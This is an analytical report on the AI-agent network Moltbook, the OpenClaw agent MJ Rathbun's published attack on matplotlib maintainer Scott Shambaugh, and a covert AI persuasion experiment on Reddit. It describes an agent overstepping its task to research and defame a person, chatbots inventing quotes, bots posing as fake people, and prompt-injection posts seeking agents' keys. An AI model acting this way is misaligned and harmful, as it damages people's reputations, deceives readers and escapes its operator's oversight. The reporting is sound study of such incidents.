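Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, which its creator, Peter Steinberger, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. People mostly use OpenClaw agents as assistants or for coding, so Moltbook was a sideline for many of them. MJ Rathbun, an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer in February 2026, also ran on OpenClaw.

Matt Schlicht, who ran an AI shopping start-up, built Moltbook in a weekend by prompting an AI to write the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*. To join, an owner pointed an agent at Moltbook's skill file, a public page of instructions for agents. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the file covered registration and proof of ownership, usually a claim the owner posted on X. It also suggested topics, such as something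 the agent had helped its "human" with that day.

Moltbook continued to influence agents after they joined. Dube and colleagues found that on every heartbeat, an agent downloaded fresh instructions from the site to "upvote generously" and to put engagement ahead of writing new posts. An agent that praised a stranger's post may have been following these instructions.

Agents posted through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each agent had a secret key, and anyone who held the key could post under that agent's name. In early February Moltbook added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant here to keep people out. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post by script.

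A post could therefore reach the site in at least three ways:

| | The agent posts on a heartbeat | The owner tells the agent to post | A person or script uses the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The owner's persona file and Moltbook's instructions | The owner | The person |
| Who chose the words? | The model | The model, following the owner's request | The person |
| Who approved publication? | Nobody | The owner, by asking for the post | The person |
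| Who held the account? | The owner | The owner | The owner, though a thief could use it |
| Who could stop it? | The owner and Moltbook | The owner and Moltbook | The person and Moltbook |

All three kinds of post look the same to a reader.

### The posts that made it famous

Within three days of opening, Moltbook had posts about machine consciousness, a religion and the end of humanity. On 29 January an account announced that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain". Its followers called themselves Crustafarians. The first hostile posts about humans appeared the next day. In one thread, "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge", an account claimed that humans had used agents as slaves and that the agents were now waking up. Other accounts discussed secret languages that would hide their conversations from people.

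*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that some observers called Moltbook a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents. The number of agents made the claim more impressive. By 3 March the site listed 2,852,409 agents and 1,772,183 posts, or only about six posts for every ten agents, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). Dube and colleagues counted 47,379 agents that had posted or commented in the 100 largest forums during the first 23 days.

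At the end of January, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. The database held keys for about 1.5 million agents and showed that roughly 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each. It also exposed private messages, according to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*. Until Moltbook fixed the fault, a stranger could have posted as almost any agent.

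### Timing as a test of human prompting

In a February 2026 study, a researcher used posting times to try to identify which Moltbook accounts ran on their own. The data were 226,938 posts from the site's first fourteen days. The researcher reasoned that an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals, whereas an owner prompts an agent whenever they think of it.

The test uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average. If an agent's gaps are 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes, the average is 30 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient is about 0.02. If the gaps are 3, 180, 12 and 600 minutes, the average is about 199 and the standard deviation is about 242, so the coefficient is about 1.2. Posts that arrive at completely random moments have a coefficient of about 1.

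The researcher left out accounts with fewer than five posts, which removed 82% of them, and sorted the other 9,838 as follows:

| Coefficient of variation | Label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

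The study treats the first two groups, 15.3% of the accounts, as autonomous and the last two, 54.8%, as influenced by humans. Dube and colleagues cite the 54.8% figure as a limitation of their own work, and 10a Labs cites the study for the claim that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence.

#### Checking the method against the shutdown

The researcher had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, so he or she needed another way to check the method. Promotional language and similar signs in the posts did not help, because they had almost no relation to the timing classes. The follower counts and names of the owners' X accounts did not help either.

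The researcher's main check on the timing classes used the security breach. According to the study, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, and it reset every agent's key before reopening on 3 February. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The researcher concludes that human-operated agents came back first and that the timing classes therefore measure a real difference.

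This is weaker support than it seems. After the reset, every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, even those who then left it alone, so the order of return mostly shows which owners were at their computers. The result is still some evidence, because those owners may also prompt their agents more often. But the study also reports that 47.9% of accounts were regular between 3 and 6 February, and attributes this to heartbeat agents needing no reconnection and returning before the humans. These two explanations contradict each other.

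The dates are also inconsistent with a 44-hour shutdown. The study dates the closure to about 17:35 UTC on 31 January and the reopening to about 13:25 on 3 February, nearly 68 hours later. However, 10a Labs recorded bursts of new posts as late as 20:53 on 31 January. If the shutdown began on 1 February, the 44-hour figure would be right, and the study's "before" period would end a day early.

#### What else makes an account look irregular

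The shutdown could also have distorted the classes. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap while the site is down. After 20 posts, its average gap is 6.1 hours and the standard deviation is 8.9, so the coefficient of variation is 1.46. The study's method would classify this regular agent as irregular, and the agent would need about two weeks of unbroken posting to bring the coefficient back below 1. The method as described removes only gaps shorter than a second. If the shutdown gap stayed in, the 54.8% figure is too high.

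The study's three-day windows after the restart don't contain that gap, and their regular share is far above 15.3%. It was 47.9% at first and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. But short windows make accounts look more regular, as the researcher acknowledges, so the true share could be well below these figures.

The method also assumes that an agent posts nearly every time it wakes, but OpenClaw lets the model decide that it has nothing to add. If an agent wakes on a fixed timer and posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its heartbeats has a coefficient of 0.71 and counts as mixed, although nobody has prompted it. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the time. If the astronomer runs CometNight on a laptop and shuts it overnight, the gaps might be 4, 4, 4 and 12 hours, which gives 0.58 and also counts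 as mixed.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an ordinary script with a timer and no language model would score close to zero. The regular accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day. Moltbook's skill file allowed agents to check the site at most every four hours, or six times a day, so many of these accounts were either posting several times per visit or not following the file.

Regular timing also doesn't show who set an agent's goal, since an owner can write "promote my coin" in a persona file once and never touch the agent again. The researcher acknowledges this, and also that most of the data processing and statistics relied on AI tools, the project took less than three weeks, and errors may remain.

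#### Where the viral posts came from

The researcher also traced six themes that had attracted press attention. For each theme, the researcher found the first post containing certain keywords, checked the timing of the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in its share of posts |
|---|---|---|
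| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Crypto promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

The study attributes the first four themes to people, and "my human" to Moltbook's skill file, which used the phrase. It does not determine where the secret languages theme came from. No theme began with a clearly regular account, and the researcher concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

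Chance could easily produce this result. Only 15.3% of the classified accounts were regular, so four picked at random would have about a 51% chance of including no regular ones. The falls in popularity are also ambiguous, since jokes on social networks fade by themselves. "My human", which the researcher attributes to the platform, fell further than three of the four themes attributed to people. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the post that supposedly began the theme was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

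People probably wrote or requested many of the famous posts. Cohney suspected this of the religion because of its structure, the leaked database shows how easily people could have done it, and the founding announcement reads like a person's joke. The timing study supports this slightly but doesn't prove it, and its figure of 15.3% is a poor estimate of the share of agents that ran by themselves.

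Its evidence on spam is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those collected by then, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. One operator was almost certainly running all four, because independent agents would not keep arriving at the same posts within seconds of each other.

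### What the agents talked about

The religion and the manifestos made up a small part of the site's content. Crustafarianism appeared in about 0.5% of posts before the shutdown, and hostility to humans in about 0.4%. Dube and colleagues sorted 272,620 substantive English posts by subject and found that science and technology accounted for 28% and economics and finance for 23%. They also read 300 posts closely and found that about 120 promoted something or tried to build a following, 103 concerned the agent's own work, and 105 discussed philosophy, psychology or policy. Some posts fit more than one category.

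Agents often wrote about themselves. Topics concerning their identity, abilities or experiences made up 10.4% of all topics but drew 21.3% of the posts. In 10a Labs' sample of posts with more than 50 comments, the largest group was about long-term memory. Posts about consciousness and subjective experience averaged 101 upvotes, compared with 27 for the memory posts, so sorting by popularity would have made the site look more philosophical than it was.

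Some of the best-connected accounts on Moltbook offered a product or service, which their owners had clearly set them up to do. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks accounts by how often they link others in the network. Its top group includes a fashion and culture magazine, a tool for connecting agents to Moltbook, an agent that launches crypto tokens, and another that tips agents in a token called MOLT.

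### Conversations that stop after one reply

Agents rarely held back-and-forth conversations. Of the 2.8 million comments that Dube and colleagues collected, 94.7% replied directly to a post, 5.2% replied to one of those comments, and 0.08% were further down the reply chain. They classified 47.9% of comments as having little substance, such as greetings, promotion and generic agreement. Their headline figure of 62.3% also includes comments that their software could not assign to any topic, so 47.9% is the safer estimate.

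The timing study recorded a link from one agent to another if the first commented on the second's post, then counted how many links ran both ways. Of 68,207 links, 1.09% were mutual (371 pairs), compared with 20% to 30% on typical human networks. But the study had full threads for only 11.6% of the comments posted in that period, so many return comments are missing. If they are missing at random and each link comes from a single comment, the true rate would be closer to 9%. That is still low, but the "23-fold" difference the study reports is probably too large.

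Goyal and colleagues matched five Moltbook forums with Reddit communities of the same name: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, where people share personal troubles. Over the same two weeks, they collected 73,899 items from Moltbook, including 9,530 posts, and 189,838 from Reddit, including 10,680 posts. Most of the items are comments.

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
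| Authors | 5,042 | 81,083 |
| Average items per author | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Share written by the top 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Authors active in two or more of the five forums | 33.8% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy of a program guessing the forum from the text | 60.3% | 74.1% |

Moltbook was new and small, so its members were more likely to come across all five forums. When Goyal and colleagues sampled Reddit's most active users, matching Moltbook's number of authors, the overlap rose only to about 2.4%.

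The Moltbook forums in the last row sounded alike mainly because the same agents were posting in all of them, rather than because language models write the same way whatever the subject. When Goyal and colleagues kept only the authors who wrote in a single forum, the program's accuracy on Moltbook rose to 80.2%, above Reddit's 73.5%.

Individual agents were easy to tell apart by their writing. A program that matched texts to 50 prolific authors was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. The difference remained large when each author contributed only ten texts. Persona files that give agents distinct voices could explain this, but agents run by spammers who repeat themselves would also be easy to identify.

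The agents' posts used "I" 72% less often and negative emotional words 64% less often than Reddit posts. The two sites differed most in offmychest, where Reddit users describe their own lives. Goyal and colleagues also compared the contexts in which key words appeared on each site, and found that agents and people discussed consciousness in much the same terms. They suggest that the models' training data included a lot of philosophy of mind. If so, an agent could write a fluent post about its own awareness without a human prompt or an inner life.

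### What fills the context window

Dube and colleagues explain these patterns by examining the text that the model receives. They measured everything the software loads for an OpenClaw agent called Corvus before the model writes a reply, which came to about 25,300 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The general instructions took about 9,600 tokens, tool descriptions about 8,000, and the persona and other standing files about 3,400. The rest was records of earlier activity and Moltbook's own instructions. A typical post of 200 tokens is less than 0.8% of the total.

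They argue that most of the site's oddities follow from this. The persona file, which typically notes that the agent starts each session fresh, comes early in the text, where models tend to give it more weight. A model trained on human writing about death and forgetting will readily respond to that note with anxious reflections. Moltbook's instruction to favour engagement helps explain the friendly but empty comments. OpenClaw doesn't automatically save what an agent reads in the feed, so the agent usually returns to a thread with no record of having been there, which would keep conversations short.

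The researchers used a program to label the emotions in posts, and fear was the most common label apart from neutral, at 42.6%. When they checked about 210 substantive posts labelled as fear, only 6.2% concerned a concrete technical risk, while 19.5% expressed anxiety about existence. They warn that the program, which was trained on human writing, probably mistook the cautious, hedged style of language models for fear.

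The account is persuasive on memory but less so on proportions. A post that makes up 0.8% of the text can still determine most of the reply, just as a short question at the end of a long document determines the answer. Dube and colleagues inspected only one agent, and an owner could easily instruct another to save notes on the agents it meets. They propose shortening the persona file, or changing its contents from session to session, to see whether agents write less about themselves. This would be a useful experiment, but nobody had run it when they wrote.

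### Whether anything emerged

Some researchers see Moltbook as more than prompts and context windows. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes it as a learning community and compares its members to programmers who answer questions on Stack Overflow, a help site, alongside their jobs. An agent that reads a fix for a memory problem and uses it in its owner's work resembles a person using such a site.

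An agent that repeats a tip from its context window has learned it only if it still uses the tip a week later. Dube and colleagues think OpenClaw's memory prevents this kind of lasting learning for most of what agents read. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also found little sign of agents adapting to one another. Their vocabulary did grow more similar, but agents that keep reading the same feed would tend to pick up the same words anyway.

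Dube and colleagues still accept that some of the behaviour is new. One agent compared checking whether a skill file is safe to the Islamic practice of judging a saying of the Prophet by the chain of people who passed it on. The standard files don't mention this practice, so the model must have drawn the parallel from its training. The researchers also argue that the site as a whole can change even when no agent remembers anything. One agent writes a phrase, another reads and alters it, and a third picks up the altered version, so the feed serves as a shared memory.

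This is a reasonable sense of emergence, and it would apply to Crustafarianism even if a person invented the religion, provided that agents then developed it among themselves. The timing study found little sign of that, because only about 9% of the posts and comments on the six themes were replies. The rest were new top-level posts. Agents could still have copied ideas from the feed into those posts, but their owners could have done the same.

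As Dube and colleagues suggest, a better test of whether agents learn from one another would give some agents a lasting memory of what they read and compare them with agents that lack it. If the agents with memory changed their habits because of what other agents wrote, and kept the changes, that would be real learning.

### Harmful posts and instructions to agents

A malicious post can do more damage on a site full of agents than on one full of people. When an agent reads a post, the text enters its context window alongside its owner's instructions, and the model may follow instructions hidden in the post. This attack is called prompt injection. Many agents can also run commands on their owners' computers, so the damage can extend beyond the site.

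10a Labs classified 228,684 posts published between 28 January and 13 February and judged 18.28% of them harmful. This figure combines very different things:

| Category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, such as appeals to fear or demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Toxic, such as insults and harassment | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Malicious, such as scams and theft of passwords or keys | 3,378 | 1.48% |
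| Harmful but not sorted further | 513 | 0.22% |

A language model sorted the posts, and 10a Labs warns that it probably put too many in the manipulative category, which included anti-human rhetoric. Experts who checked a sample also disagreed with the model most often in that category.

Spam also raised the total. On 31 January two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. Most repeated a slogan that offered to trade votes and ended "No more humans". If all of these posts counted as harmful, the harmful share without them would be about 15.6%. 10a Labs thinks one person probably ran both accounts, so one person's script probably produced several thousand of the site's anti-human posts.

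The 1.48% is the most worrying of the three main categories, even though it is the smallest. A cybersecurity expert reviewed these posts by hand. Some offered a free skill that would install itself in the agent's permanent files. Others promised free access to an expensive model through a server that could read everything the agent sent. One account complained that its human kept sharing secret keys and asked other agents what their keys were. Such posts are clearly dangerous, but the damage is unknown because 10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed them.

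### Meta buys the registry

On 10 March 2026, Meta announced that it had agreed to acquire Moltbook (Bloomberg Government, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). Neither side disclosed the price. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, started at Meta's Superintelligence Labs on 16 March (TechRadar, *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*). OpenAI had hired Steinberger in February (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Moltbook might be a fad but that OpenClaw was not.

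Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, explained the purchase in an internal post quoted by The Decoder, writing that Moltbook's team had created a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". The aim makes sense because when agents start dealing with businesses on people's behalf, those businesses will want to know whose agents they are.

Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* reports that owners had verified just under 200,000 of the 2.8 million agents on Moltbook, or about 7%. Verification ties an agent to an X account, which may not identify a person. Of the 18,651 owner accounts in the timing study, 31% had no followers, and the researcher suspects that people created them just for Moltbook. Even a reliable registry would show only who owns an agent, not whether the owner, the model or somebody with a stolen key wrote a given post.

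Activity on Moltbook peaked well before the sale, with the number of active agents highest on 31 January, comments on 5 February and posts on 7 February. All three then fell sharply, but the site kept running. Its counter showed more than 1.4 million posts three weeks after launch and 1.77 million on 3 March. Shah told existing users that they could keep using the site for the time being, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, from June 2026, still describes it as a working site.

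## An agent's public attack on a software maintainer, February 2026

On 11 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published an article of about 1,100 words accusing Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, of prejudice. He had rejected the agent's code less than two hours earlier. The agent apologised the same day, and its operator came forward about six days later. By then a news site had published statements about Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

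Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free chart-drawing library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. He tells the story over four posts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and includes evidence against his own interpretation of it.

### The rejected code

Matplotlib's developers work on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by opening a "pull request" and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Shambaugh had found that swapping one array function for another would make a small operation faster. He wrote up the problem and the solution, ran the benchmarks and labelled the task a "good first issue" instead of making the change himself. He says this took longer than the fix would have. The project keeps such tasks for newcomers, so they can learn how to contribute by making a small change that has a real effect.

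MJ Rathbun responded to the issue with pull request 31132. According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log on the agent's website, it wrote a script to find where the swap was safe, changed three files, and measured a fall from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. Shambaugh closed the request, noting that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop who can show that they understand any new code. The agent was easy to recognise because its profile, as Willison (2026) noticed, had a row of the crab and lobster emoji associated with OpenClaw.

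The agent then ran ordinary GitHub commands to look up Shambaugh's profile and list his past pull requests. It wrote the article, uploaded it to its website and posted a link under the closed request. In the comment, which Willison reproduces, the agent told him to "Judge the code, not the coder." These steps appear in the log under "Counterattack", along with a note that the first link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down", to consider appealing to the other maintainers, and to document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

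The agent responded to the closed pull request with a blog article. Its operator had told it to blog frequently about its work, so publishing was one of its routine actions, as tweeting had been for ChaosGPT.

### What the article got wrong

The article was right that Shambaugh had closed the request because of who wrote it, without reviewing the code. Its other main claims were false, misleading or guesswork.

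| Claim | What is known |
|---|---|
| Shambaugh decided that AI agents were not welcome | He was applying matplotlib's published rule |
| He felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom" | The agent had no evidence of his motives, and he had found this improvement himself and left it for a beginner |
| He was a hypocrite, since the project had merged his own 25% speed-up | The rule concerns who does the beginners' tasks, so the size of the speed-up is beside the point |
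| Only prejudice stood in the way of a good change | The maintainers later judged the speed-up too fragile and too dependent on the machine to merge from anyone |

Shambaugh adds that the agent searched the wider internet for personal information about him, used it to argue that he was "better than this", and presented invented details as fact. He does not list the invented details.

Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) preserves the apology, in which the agent says it "crossed a line", accepts that the project had reserved the issue for new human contributors, and says it should have asked for clarification. But the agent left the original article online and kept submitting code to other projects.

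### The operator's account

The operator, who remains anonymous, published a statement that Shambaugh reproduces. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. Nobody has said which model wrote the article.

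The operator says they gave the agent very little guidance, mostly in messages of five to ten words. When the agent told them about a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the bad reaction to its attack, they say they told it only to "act more professional". They then left it running for six more days and did not explain why.

The operator's denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". They almost certainly left out a "not", since the rest of the statement makes the opposite claim. They also apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports.

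Outsiders can no longer check much of this. By 21 February the agent's GitHub profile carried a notice that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely", and the operator had deleted its virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The deletion probably destroyed the messages that would show what the operator asked the agent to do.

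### What the persona file said

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It begins by telling the agent that it is important and "a scientific programming God!" It then tells the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and support free speech. Under "Don't stand down", it tells the agent not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Under "The Only Real Rule", it tells the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and says that everything else is "fair game".

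Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It has none of the elaborate prompting that people often use to get around a model's training. He finds it easy to see how a model given this file would write an angry article about someone who had rejected its code.

But the article only partly matches the file. The file also makes brevity mandatory, with one-sentence answers where possible, and includes the phrase "charm over cruelty". It contains nothing about prejudice or the rights of AI contributors. The model acted on the combative lines, ignored several of the restraining ones, and most likely took the language of discrimination from its training. One of Shambaugh's readers called the article a generic "callout" post adapted to the occasion, and a model could have learned from the many such posts online.

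The operator's responsibility depends partly on who wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md. The default version includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator says they do not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared. They also say the agent spent time on Moltbook early on, so it could have picked up the attitude there and written it into the file.

The wording suggests otherwise. The free speech line misspells "amendment", and the opening has "Your" for "You're", which are mistakes that people make far more often than language models do. Shambaugh also noticed that the operator's statement has curly apostrophes and the agent's posts have straight ones, and took this as a sign that different authors wrote them. In his copy of SOUL.md, every apostrophe is straight except the four in "Don't stand down". By his test, somebody probably pasted that line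 in. This is weak evidence, since some models also produce curly apostrophes, but it suggests that the operator added the line that most encouraged a fight.

Other lines sound more like a model's writing, and the operator could have got them by using OpenClaw's stock prompt for rewriting the file.

### Who decided to attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without anyone directing or approving it. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person writing the article or prompting a chatbot by hand.

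The activity data mostly count against the last possibility. Shambaugh collected the agent's GitHub records and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept that up by hand. But the records would look the same if an operator had sent a single message, such as "write a post about how unfair this is". Activity times can't identify who suggested an action, which also limited the timing study of Moltbook.

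Shambaugh says that humans posing as bots produced an estimated 54% of Moltbook's activity. He appears to be citing that study, but irregular posting times are much weaker evidence than his claim requires.

On whether the operator ordered the attack, there is some evidence on each side:

- The agent commented on GitHub that its guidance to avoid arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, which agrees with the operator's account. But the same comment is confused about who deployed it, and the agent's statements are poor evidence in any case.
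- The agent attacked nobody else and apologised quickly, and a troll would have had little reason to expect this one article to spread. An embarrassed troll might also have told it to apologise.
- The operator waited six days, stayed anonymous and had every reason to play down their part.
- Somebody launched a RATHBUN crypto coin within an hour or two of the story going viral on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh thinks opportunists did this, which is likely after what happened with Truth Terminal.

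When Schneier (2026) relayed the story in *Malicious AI*, a reader objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The persona file has since resolved part of the objection, but the operator's messages from that night are still missing.

Shambaugh's ranking seems about right, although his 20% may be a little low given how little effort one message would have taken. In the most likely account, which combines the three explanations, the operator gave the agent its defiant character and blog and told it to stop asking, and the model improvised the rest.

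| | If the operator's account is true | If the operator ordered the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The operator set the coding goal; the retaliation came from the model and its persona file | The operator |
| Who chose the words? | The model | The model, at the operator's request |
| Who approved publication? | Nobody, because the operator had told the agent not to ask | The operator |
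| Who held the account and paid for the models? | The operator | The operator |
| Who could stop it? | The operator and GitHub | The operator and GitHub |

Shambaugh wrote in his first post that no central actor could shut such agents down. That is true of the software, which runs on people's own machines. But GitHub hosted this agent's account, website and comments, and could have removed them all.

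Shambaugh also compares the episode to tests at Anthropic in which models threatened to expose an affair to avoid being shut down. The agent published its attack at once and made no threats, so this was not blackmail. But it did try to pressure a maintainer into accepting code that millions of people would run, and Shambaugh is right to find that alarming. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents being tested had used false identities to pressure a real maintainer.

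### The readers who took the agent's side

About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, though this is an impression, as he does not describe any count. It is unclear how many of the commenters were people, since at least one comment on his own blog identified its author as an OpenClaw agent.

The maintainer noticed that readers usually took the agent's side when someone had linked them directly to its article, and less often when they had started from his post or the GitHub thread. This makes sense, because the article left out the reason for the rule. Checking the article meant finding a pull request, a policy and an issue label, which few people do for a quarrel between strangers.

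Shambaugh was unusually well placed to respond. He knew at once that he was dealing with an agent and not an obsessive person who might come after him. He had already removed his details from data brokers, and he could spend hours that day drafting a reply. He thinks that the reply worked, for now, but that the next thousand targets will not be ready.

### How the text spread

On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published a report on the case that attributed quotes to Shambaugh. He had never spoken to its reporters, and the quotes did not appear in his post. He guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot to collect them. His site blocks AI tools, so the chatbot may have made up plausible quotes instead.

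Ars Technica took the story down that day and later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. Its senior AI reporter apologised and accepted responsibility. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what was wrong with it, because some readers thought the withdrawal meant the attack had never happened. He still considers this an example of accountability working, because more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to lose. He had no similar way to pressure MJ Rathbun's operator.

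In its log, the agent boasted of making the attack a "permanent public record". Ars Technica published an invented quote with a similar phrase, in which Shambaugh warned that inaccurate claims can become part of a "persistent public record". Shambaugh then used that phrase himself to describe the Ars Technica article. The chatbot that invented the quote may have arrived at the phrase by chance, but it is at least possible that it had read the agent's posts and attributed a version of the agent's words to Shambaugh.

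Smaller distortions followed. Shambaugh's figure was a quarter of the comments he had seen, but The Decoder reported it as a quarter of the people who commented. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, stored the agent's apology under a summary about a programmer making peace with matplotlib's design and sharing workflow tips. The summary rates the post 5 out of 100 for importance and describes it as having no relevance to AI safety. Its writer, human or AI, seems to have worked from the title, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", rather than the apology stored on the same page.

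Shambaugh worried most about what a chatbot would tell a future employer who asked about him. When he tried several, they often ended the conversation, and he attributed this to safety filters reacting to a sensitive subject. A commenter suggested a more likely reason that Claude did this. People hoping to disable the agent had filled its GitHub pages with a test string that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. If this was the reason, they had also made it harder for anyone using Claude to look into the case.

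### What projects did about agents' code

Matplotlib already had a policy on generative AI when the agent arrived. *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* calls the policy clear and estimates that the agent broke it within four days of being deployed. Other projects had also been reacting to large numbers of AI-written submissions. In January, cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security bug reports because so many were AI-generated. On 29 January, Scientific Python, which brings together projects like matplotlib, published an essay by Stéfan van der Walt on how communities should handle AI contributions.

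These measures limit the demands on maintainers' time, which agents can use up with almost no effort from their operators. The agent argued against the human-contributor rule on the grounds that a faster function is faster whoever wrote it. That argument is reasonable where the only aim is better code, and Shambaugh thinks agents could eventually do a lot to improve software. It fails for a beginners' task, because the project gives up a quick fix to gain a contributor. One commenter called it inconsistent to reserve the task for learners and then decide that the change was not worth merging, since a human newcomer would have wasted the same effort. Another replied that the newcomer would at least have received feedback and learned from it.

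An agent with saved files could in principle become a long-term contributor, but this one was gone within about two weeks. Its operator could switch it off at any time, and nobody else could have taken responsibility for its code.

The rule is easiest to enforce against agents that identify themselves, as MJ Rathbun did. Maintainers might well review code from an agent with an ordinary name and no crab emoji. One of Shambaugh's readers suggested charging agents $100 in bitcoin for each submission, so that careless operators would lose money. Another wondered whether a determined agent would then extort the fee from strangers. Shambaugh wants platforms to enforce rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners and that hold operators liable.

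## Agents posing as people to sway opinion, 2024 to 2026

MJ Rathbun's profile made it fairly obvious that it was an agent, so readers could take that into account. Other operators have tried to change people's opinions, mostly about politics, by giving language models accounts that pass as ordinary people. They presumably expect readers to give more weight to a stranger's opinion than to a program's. The best-documented early case was an academic experiment.

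### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a symbol called a delta to replies that change or seriously challenge their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts without telling the members.

In many of the replies, the bots claimed invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the researchers also had a second AI read the posting history of the person they were answering and guess that person's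 age, race, gender, location and politics, which they believed would make the replies more effective.

Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes the team's assurance that researchers reviewed the comments before posting "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published". Someone on the team therefore presumably read and approved the supposed assault survivor's comment. The review may have caught insults or dangerous advice, but the team did not treat false identities as harmful, since they were part of the design.

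The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the team wrote in its draft paper that the bots persuaded people at three to six times the human rate. If that multiple applied to the bots' overall delta rate of 7.7%, human commenters would have earned a delta on roughly 1.3% to 2.6% of their comments.

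The comparison probably overstates how persuasive the bots were relative to people, because many Reddit users post a quick joke or a one-line objection, whereas the bots wrote only to persuade. The bots' invented identities also make it unclear how much of the result came from the model's skill in arguing and how much from lying about who was speaking. A poster who gave a delta to the bot posing as a trauma counsellor, for example, may have been deferring to professional experience that did not exist.

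On Saturday 26 April 2025 the forum's moderators told members about the experiment and wrote that "it has not been done before" was no excuse. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the principal investigator a warning. Reddit, which said it had learned of the experiment only afterwards, issued formal legal demands against the researchers. The researchers had left their names off the draft and later decided not to publish the results.

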